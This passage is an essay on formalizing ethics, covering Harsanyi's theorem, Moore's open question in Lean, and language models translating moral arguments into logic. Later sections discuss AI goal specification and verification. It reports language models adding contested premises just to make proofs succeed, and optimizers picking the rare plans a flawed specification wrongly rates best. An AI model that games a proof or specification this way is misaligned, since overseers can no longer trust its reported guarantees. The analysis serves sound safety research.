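In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think it provides the ethical justification Harsanyi needs. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead add assumptions to Harsanyi's theorem until its conclusion can have a utilitarian meaning.

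Greaves argues that Sen and Weymark's objection is largely about words, and calls it "a semantic storm in a teacup". Before the 1940s, she suggests, "well-being" didn't refer to any one exact quantity. People could often say which of two lives was better, but their use of the word didn't settle how much better. If so, utilitarians had no other exact quantity in mind for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. He made a vague word exact, as Carnap recommended, and then proved something about the result. Sen and Weymark's complaint is like Strawson's objection to Carnap, that replacing a vague word with an exact one changes the subject.

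The square-root example supports her on one important point. The theorem favours the equal distribution whether we describe the people as having welfare of 100, 0 and 49 or of 10, 0 and 7, because both descriptions are based on the same facts about lotteries and the same weighting of the two people. The choice of scale changes only the name of the theory. Utilitarians have to reject the verdict if they use the first scale but can accept it if they use the second.

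Greaves's argument is weaker if welfare has a natural scale. Suppose that welfare is the number of hours someone spends in a particular pleasant state. Then 100 hours is more than twice 49, whatever anyone thinks about lotteries, and a utilitarian who adds up hours disagrees substantively with Harsanyi's ranking. Greaves presents her view of what "well-being" meant as tentative, and it may be right for most uses of the word but not all.

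Some critics reject Harsanyi's premises instead. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the overall ranking shouldn't have to obey expected utility theory. If two patients need the same kidney and it would be equally good for either to get it, tossing a coin seems better than handing it to one of them, but the second premise implies that it can't be. Diamond understood the premise and thought it was false, so this isn't a case of misformalization.

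Whether Sen and Weymark have found a misformalization depends on what "welfare" meant beforehand. If it already referred to an exact quantity, the formal argument for utilitarianism is missing a hypothesis, much like the theorems that omit a condition, and adding the hypothesis "each person's utility equals their welfare" would repair it. People could then argue about whether that hypothesis is true. If Greaves is right, there was no exact intended statement for Harsanyi's theorem to differ from, and the added hypothesis is partly a decision about how to use the word "welfare".

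## Whether mathematical checks can protect formal ethics

The disputes over "ought", "harm" and "welfare" suggest a pessimistic argument about formal ethics as a whole:

- Checks on a mathematical statement work because experts agree on what it should say, because some examples are beyond dispute, and because people can prove that rival definitions are equivalent.
- Ethical terms have none of these advantages.
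- So no check can show that someone has proved the right ethical statement.

Some checks work without any of these advantages. Leo-II found the contradiction in Gödel's axioms without requiring agreement about God. But a search for contradictions can only show that something is wrong. To have reason to think a formal statement is right, people need something to compare it with, and the pessimist thinks ethics can't supply that.

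### Do experts agree on what they mean?

In the 1750s Leonhard Euler observed that the number of corners of a polyhedron, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6. The philosopher Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* retells the next century's arguments about this formula as a classroom discussion. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so the total is 4. A square picture frame has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so the total is 0. Mathematicians who knew the formula disagreed for decades about which objects it applied to. Some said these objects weren't polyhedra and tightened the definition to exclude them, while others accepted them as polyhedra and restricted the theorem.

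They reached agreement largely by trying to prove things. The total turned out to depend on the surface. If the surface is in one piece with g holes through it, and no face has a hole of its own, the total is 2 − 2g, which gives 2 for the cube and 0 for the frame. After that, it mattered much less which solids were called "polyhedra".

Mathematicians often call a map between two objects "canonical", but Buzzard (2024) points out in *Grothendieck's use of equality* that the word has no formal meaning. Using it is safe when only one map will do. For example, there are two standard ways to construct the real numbers, and exactly one map between the results preserves arithmetic, so treating them as the same does little harm. By contrast, any two groups with five elements have the same structure, but four different maps match them up, and nothing singles one out. As Eckl (2026) recounts in *Grothendieck's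 Equality vs Voevodsky's Equality*, Buzzard also found mathematicians using "canonical" for constructions that depend on an arbitrary choice of sign. He doesn't think they use the word mindlessly, but when they have to write down exactly what they mean, they sometimes find more work to do.

Mathematicians can formalize a subject before they fully agree on its terms, and formalizing it can help them agree. The pessimist can answer that mathematicians don't have to choose one notion of polyhedron, since they can keep several and prove a theorem about each, but a doctor deciding whether a treatment would harm a patient can't act on several answers at once.

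That difference is real, but it concerns what to do, not what a formula means. Peter Diamond rejected one of Harsanyi's premises because he understood it, and a Kantian can usually tell whether a formula states utilitarianism correctly. So experts often agree on what a named theory claims even when they disagree about whether it is true. They agree much less about everyday words such as "harm", and the pessimist's case is stronger there.

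### Moral judgments as test cases

Ethics does have examples that almost nobody disputes. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls mentioned our confidence that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He proposed a method, reflective equilibrium, in which people look for principles that fit such judgments, then adjust both until the two are consistent. A formal definition of injustice that didn't count slavery as unjust would fail at once, much as a definition of area would if it gave the wrong area for a disc.

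In reflective equilibrium, a good theory can overturn even a firm judgment. Many people were once sure that wives should obey their husbands. So if a formal theory gives a shocking verdict, its defender can say that the judgment it contradicts is wrong.

This reply matters less for translation than it may seem, because a test of a translation checks whether the formula matches what the theory implies, not whether the theory is right. Kant wrote in 1797 that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding, and most people think he was wrong. A formula that permits the lie still fails as a formalization of Kant's own view, however sensible its verdict, but the same verdict counts in its favour as a formalization of Korsgaard's reading, which Singh uses. People can agree on both points even if they disagree about whether the lie is wrong.

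Even so, a failed test doesn't show where the mistake is. Singh discusses a standard objection to Kant in which a man's maxim is that, being a man, he will marry another man to share his life with him. Critics say reproduction would stop if every man did this, so Kant's rule seems to prohibit it. Kantians often answer that the maxim should begin "When I love a man", which everyone could follow. If a formal system prohibited the marriage, the mistake could be in the formal rule, the description of the maxim, or Kant's theory itself. Mathematicians face a milder version of this problem. Aristotle's tiny counterexample to Erdős problem 56 could have meant that the conjecture was false or that the statement lacked a hypothesis, and people had to check the problem's history to decide.

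Some tests don't depend on any moral view at all. Olson considers a woman, Karli, whose maxim is never to help others, so that she has time for leisure. If everyone followed it, nobody would help Karli, and she needs help to stay alive, so the maxim is wrong. From this he derives a formula that he explains as "Karli must help some agent(s)":

Obl(For(∃x Does(karli, help(x)), LeisureTime(karli)))

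By Olson's own rule for reading such formulas, this one means that Karli has a duty to help someone for the purpose of having leisure time. It differs from the English sentence because his definition of "obligatory" negates the act but not the purpose. This is a reading of his definitions, not a published criticism, but readers can check it without accepting Kant's ethics.

### Definitions that nobody can prove equivalent

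Mathematicians also work with rival definitions that aren't equivalent. Over the whole real line, sin(x)/x is integrable under some standard definitions of the integral but not others, so authors say which one they are using. When the choice of definition affects a decision, as it does with harm, a failed proof of equivalence is still informative because it leads to a particular case, such as the officer on the riverbank, that counts as harm under one definition but not the other. People can then argue about that case instead of about "harm" in general.

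Kant's rule provides another example. Olson describes three readings of the "contradiction" that makes a maxim wrong. On the logical reading, the act becomes inconceivable once everyone does it. This condemns false promises, because the practice of promising would no longer exist, but it doesn't condemn murder, which remains conceivable. On the teleological reading, the maxim conflicts with purposes that rational agents have by nature, such as happiness. On Korsgaard's practical reading, the act stops achieving its purpose once everyone does it. This condemns both false promises and murder, since someone who murders a rival to get a job can't hold it securely if everyone else does the same. Olson chose the practical reading partly because it deals with murder without extra assumptions. A formal version of each reading would let people see which verdicts depend on that choice.

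People can also use a theorem without accepting its premises. An impossibility theorem shows that certain principles can't all be true, so people who accept different ones each learn what they have to give up. Tobias Nipkow found gaps in published proofs of Arrow's theorem without having to decide whether Arrow's conditions on voting were reasonable. According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, one lemma needed an extra proof of 20 lines, and the central lemma of another proof left out material in two places.

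Philosophers can also use computers to show that a conclusion doesn't follow. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) writes Spinoza's axioms in Lean to test two propositions from his *Ethics*: that no two substances share an attribute, and that God is the only substance. The project removes or adds assumptions and looks for counter-models, which are imaginary universes where the assumptions hold but the proposition is false. A single counter-model proves that the assumptions aren't enough, a result that an atheist and a Spinozist can both accept.

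Readers still have to agree that the Lean axioms are Spinoza's. The same goes for impossibility theorems. A reader who rejects a premise of a formal theorem may be rejecting only its formal version, and could consistently accept what the philosopher meant. Conditional theorems therefore don't require readers to agree that the premises are true, but the premises still have to express what the philosopher meant.

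### Moore's question in Lean

G. E. Moore's "open question" argument, from *Principia Ethica* (1903), is stronger support for the pessimist's view. If "good" is defined as, for example, "producing more pleasure than pain", someone who understands all the words can still ask whether an act that produces more pleasure than pain is good, but they can't seriously ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore held that the same question can be asked of any proposed definition of this kind, and concluded that none of them captures what "good" means.

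Suppose that a Lean file already has functions that measure the pleasure and pain an act produces. Someone could then write:

```
def Good (x : Act) : Prop := Pleasure x > Pain x

theorem hedonism (x : Act) :
    Pleasure x > Pain x → Good x := fun h => h
```

The proof just returns its assumption, and Lean accepts this because `Good x` is defined as `Pleasure x > Pain x`. In English, the same sentence is a claim that philosophers have debated for more than two thousand years.

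As an argument about meaning, Moore's would also rule out correct definitions that aren't obvious. People who understand "continuous" can wonder whether the ε–δ definition captures it, and they learn something when they conclude that it does. People knew the word "water" long before anyone discovered that water is H₂O. But "good" may be special, because calling an act good also recommends it. Some philosophers think we use "good" only to recommend, in which case no formal predicate could mean the same.

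The author can limit the damage by leaving `Good` undefined, as Gödel did with "positive", and writing the link between pleasure and goodness as a hypothesis. The theorem then reads "if whatever produces more pleasure than pain is good, then ...", and anyone who finds Moore's question open can see the premise they doubt. The same premise is easier to overlook in a definition, especially one with a reassuring name. Stating the link as a hypothesis doesn't answer Moore's question, but it stops a formal proof from appearing to settle it.

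In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, are "essentially contested". People who use them properly will always dispute their proper use, because each side claims that its own use best follows the same admired examples. If he is right, anyone who gives an exact definition of democracy takes a side in the dispute, and so does anyone who calls that definition faithful.

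This rules out a neutral definition of the unqualified word, but one side's view can still be formalized accurately. A theorem can be about democracy as majority rule, and supporters of majority rule can check whether the formula matches their view. The theorem's author then has to keep the qualification when describing the result, because "Democracy is incompatible with X" would be a misleading title for a theorem about majority rule.

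So the pessimistic argument fails for named theories and conditional claims, where people can check a translation without settling any moral question. It largely succeeds for everyday moral words used without qualification, which are the words people most often want a computer to reason about.

### Language models that translate moral arguments

Since 2024, researchers have used language models to turn everyday moral reasoning into logic. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes Logic-Explainer, a system built around GPT-3.5. The model reads a sentence such as "I crushed the frog", guesses which moral norm the act violates, and writes an explanation. It then translates the explanation into Prolog, a language for logical rules, and a solver tries to derive a violation. If the solver fails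 or derives a different violation from the one the model guessed, the model adds missing premises, revises its guess and tries again.

The researchers supply the rule that physically harming an animal violates the norm of care. To apply it to the frog, the solver has to connect "crush" with "physical harm", which it does partly by measuring how similar words are. The model's premises lead from crushing to compression and then to a pushing force. "Pushing force" scores 0.823 for similarity to "physical harm", above the threshold of 0.5. By the same score, gently pushing a dog off the sofa would seem to count as harming it.

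Quan and colleagues count an explanation as logically valid if the solver derives the violation that the model guessed. Separately, they compared the guesses with human labels, using a score on which 100 is perfect:

| | Before refinement | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 166 easier sentences: explanations counted as valid | 40.4% | 65.1% |
| 166 easier sentences: score against human labels | 52.8 | 57.6 |
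| 145 harder sentences: explanations counted as valid | 31.7% | 55.2% |
| 145 harder sentences: score against human labels | 58.3 | 58.6 |

On the harder sentences, the share of valid explanations rose by more than 23 points, while agreement with people hardly changed. Humans scored above 83 on both sets. The refinement made the model and the solver agree far more often but did little to make their answers correct. Human reviewers examined only a sample of failed explanations and found that about 82% lacked a plausible premise.

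An explanation can pass this check and still be wrong. From "I left from the prison without checking out", the system concluded that the speaker had defied authority, on the premise that leaving without permission is disobedience towards the guards. The solver found a proof that used every premise, but the speaker could have been a visitor who forgot to sign the register.

In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) tested GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model on 103 arguments, 47 of them typical of bioethics, using four logics and the proof assistant Isabelle. Each model translated the premises, an explanation and the conclusion into one of the logics. The system checked that the premises were consistent, which guards against vacuous proofs, and Isabelle then searched for a proof. If it found none, the model revised the explanation, up to three times. The best combination,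 GPT-4o with a simple deontic logic called KD, succeeded on 80 of the 103 arguments (77.67%).

In one of these arguments, a patient who is severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The conclusion is that you ought to give it. Isabelle couldn't complete the first proof, and GPT-4o's repair depended on the logic:

- In KD, it added that when the life-saving benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment no longer applies, you ought to treat.
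- In the logic of Carmo and Jones, it added that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence.
- In ordinary first-order logic, it added an exception to the principle of respecting autonomy.

The KD premise comes close to restating the conclusion. The precedence premise is a substantial moral principle, and someone who thinks a patient's earlier wishes should still count would reject it. In both cases the model added the step that people would argue about because the proof needed it. A higher success rate may therefore mean that the model is better at finding the missing premise, or only that it assumes one more readily. Farjami and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess whether the added premises are the ones most natural to people.

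These models are old, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes in translating mathematics. That should help with errors like the dog on the sofa but is less likely to help with added premises, because a better model will also be better at finding an assumption that completes the proof.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses logic for a more modest purpose. To provide real dilemmas for training a small model to argue about ethics, a larger model extracted conflicts of duty from four classic novels. For each conflict, it wrote a formula for the situation and one for each duty. Z3, an automatic solver, then checked that each duty could be fulfilled in the situation, but not both together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.

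In *Les Misérables*, for example, Jean Valjean learns that another man is on trial in his place. If he confesses, the workers who depend on his factory will suffer. One could encode this as "if he confesses, the factory closes", with a duty to confess and a duty to keep the factory open. Z3 would confirm that he can't do both. It would give the same result even if he could hand the factory to a manager before confessing, because the formula leaves that option out. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues state that Z3 checks the encoding, not the story, and that their encoding can't express that one duty outweighs another, which many dilemmas depend on.

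They trained the small model by having it judge its own arguments. Reversing the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterward. But this greater consistency was not a sign of better moral judgment. The model still sided with the person telling the story about as often as before, it accepted the user's framing more often, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The logic check didn't cause these problems, since training on made-up dilemmas had similar effects.

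Consistency can also come from a translation that leaves too much out. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes a project that translates language models' moral answers into modal logic to look for contradictions. In a case about a mother with dementia, a model answered that the situation raises complex moral questions about honesty, compassion and the rights of vulnerable people. The translation turns that whole sentence into the letter Q. Nothing the model later says about honesty can contradict Q unless another formula connects them. Peregrin and Svoboda's criterion of ambitiousness was meant to catch this fault.

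### What "machine-checked" suggests to a reader

In October 2013, after Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo had checked Scott's version of Gödel's argument for God's existence by computer, ABC News ran a story headlined "Computer Scientists 'Prove' God Exists". The check showed that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but the headline left the axioms out. A moral conclusion could easily be reported without its axioms too, particularly if an AI system wrote them and nobody can say who endorsed them.

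A paper on how institutions survive contains a more careful example. Murad Farzulla had used Lean to check a theorem about a score for "ethical survival". The theorem shows that the score rises with α, which stands for how well an institution's decisions match the preferences of the people affected. Friction lowers the score, and he had defined friction as

F = σ(1 + ε)/(1 + α),

where σ stands for how much people have at stake and ε for lost information. Raising α makes the denominator larger and F smaller, so the score has to rise. The theorem follows from where he put α in the formula, and it would hold whatever happens in real institutions.

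Farzulla later retracted this definition of friction, and on July 30, 2026, he withdrew the theorem as evidence, though Lean still accepts it. In the current version of *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, Farzulla (2026) distinguishes whether Lean has checked the encoded theorem, whether the encoding matches the paper's claim, and whether the variables correspond to anything real. He also warns readers not to treat the number of checked theorems, 36, as a measure of strength. Few authors are this explicit, and a reader who saw only "36 theorems, no `sorry`" would probably have overrated the content.

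None of these projects measured whether a machine-checked label makes people more likely to believe a moral conclusion. It probably does, because the label is true and sounds decisive but doesn't cover the premises. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues raise a related worry that their own method could produce persuasive rationalizations for a verdict chosen in advance, because it trains a model to argue for any assigned ethical theory in the same confident style.

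Critics can, however, examine a formal argument more closely than an essay. They can have the proof assistant list every axiom, then delete one and see whether the conclusion still follows. Someone who distrusts the fever argument can find the premise about precedence in the file, whereas an essay might have left it unstated. The label "machine-checked" does the most harm when it appears without the list of axioms. A longer description, such as "Isabelle derived this duty from the following four premises, two of which a language model added", would give readers the right amount of confidence.

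### Writing down an AI system's goal

A flawed formal definition can do damage without persuading anyone if a machine acts on it directly, whereas a misleading proof has to persuade somebody first. In Singh's drone example, an AI system has to decide whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. It must first turn the situation into a maxim, and Singh calls that translation an open problem. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, notes that coding values directly into an artificial agent is very hard and that mistakes may have severe consequences.

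One response is to avoid defining "good" at all. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) works this out in detail. The proposal starts with a large record of one person's behaviour or brain activity, and defines a mathematical model of that person as, roughly, the simplest programs that reproduce the record. In a hypothetical process, this model gets an enormous computer and unlimited time to think about what matters, then writes down a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. The AI system's goal is to maximize that score. To pursue it, the system only has to reason about what the process would produce, without running all of it.

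Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. The formula contains no moral terms, so nobody has to agree on a definition of welfare or harm before writing it. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a forum post about a later proposal, liked Christiano's formula for being more neutral about the nature of morality than that proposal.

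But the formula can fail to mean what its author intended. The simplest program that reproduces a record of someone's ordinary life might behave quite differently from that person after a thousand years of solitary thought. The commenter also doubts that people's basic norms determine their moral views, because their surroundings and the status they compete for matter so much. If so, the result could depend on details of the imaginary room that nobody thought of as moral choices. One can also still ask Moore's question of whether what the model writes down is good.

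Others propose specifying what an AI system must not do, which is usually easier than specifying all the goals it should have. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), this approach needs a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which is a property the system should have; and a verifier, which guarantees that the system has that property according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on a probability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends research of this kind.

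In Pollack's terms, a verifier can settle "Is it a theorem?", but people have to answer "What theorem is it?" for both the specification and the world model. Critics have concentrated on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs of this kind apply to a model and not to the world, and that nobody can model things like human bodies or societies in enough detail to support strong guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of this objection, saying that the model doesn't have to be complete and that, where it is uncertain, it should if feasible err on the side of including too many possible effects. That may work for a machine tool, but it is much harder to see how it would work for a system that talks to millions of people.

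The specification can be wrong even if the world model is perfect. A hospital might put an AI system in charge of the medicines on a ward, on the condition that no patient ends up worse off than if the system had done nothing. The designers intend the comparison to be with the care that nurses used to give. But the nurses have stopped handing out medicine, so in the formal model patients get none if the system does nothing. A plan to give everyone half a dose satisfies this specification, since half a dose is better than none, and the verifier correctly proves that the plan is safe under the specification. The designers agreed about what they wanted, so this is an ordinary misformalization rather than a dispute over a contested concept. They chose the wrong default, and the two formal accounts of harm differ over the same choice.

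Earlier work has the same limitation. *Formal Raising* (2026) reports that Louise Dennis and colleagues verified that an autonomous system always selects the available plan that a policy specified by someone ranks as most ethical. If the ranking is wrong, the verification guarantees that the system will follow it anyway. *Formal Raising* proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development. This would give people more chances to notice a bad specification, but it could also train the system to satisfy that specification.

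In mathematics, a wrong statement usually has no effect until somebody tries to use it. The wrong exponent in the Prime Number Theorem project wasted only a little time. On the hospital ward, however, patients receive half doses from the first day the specification is used. People may notice only when patients fail to recover, and they may look for the cause elsewhere because the system has a proof of safety.

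A system that searches for the best plan also makes rare errors common. Suppose it can choose among a million plans, and its formal goal scores all but ten of them as the designers would. A reviewer who examines a thousand plans at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one of the ten. But if the error puts those ten at the top, the system will choose one of them every time. Aristotle did something similar with Erdős problem 480, but the only result was a corrected statement.

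Designers can reduce the risk by having people review the plan a system chooses before it acts, rather than a random sample of plans. They can also require the system to satisfy several specifications at once, which the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows. On the ward, one specification could compare the plan with no treatment, and another could compare it with the nurses' usual care. The plan to give half doses would fail the second. Designers can then use rival definitions without choosing between them. But when the definitions conflict, a long enough list will rule out every plan, including doing nothing.
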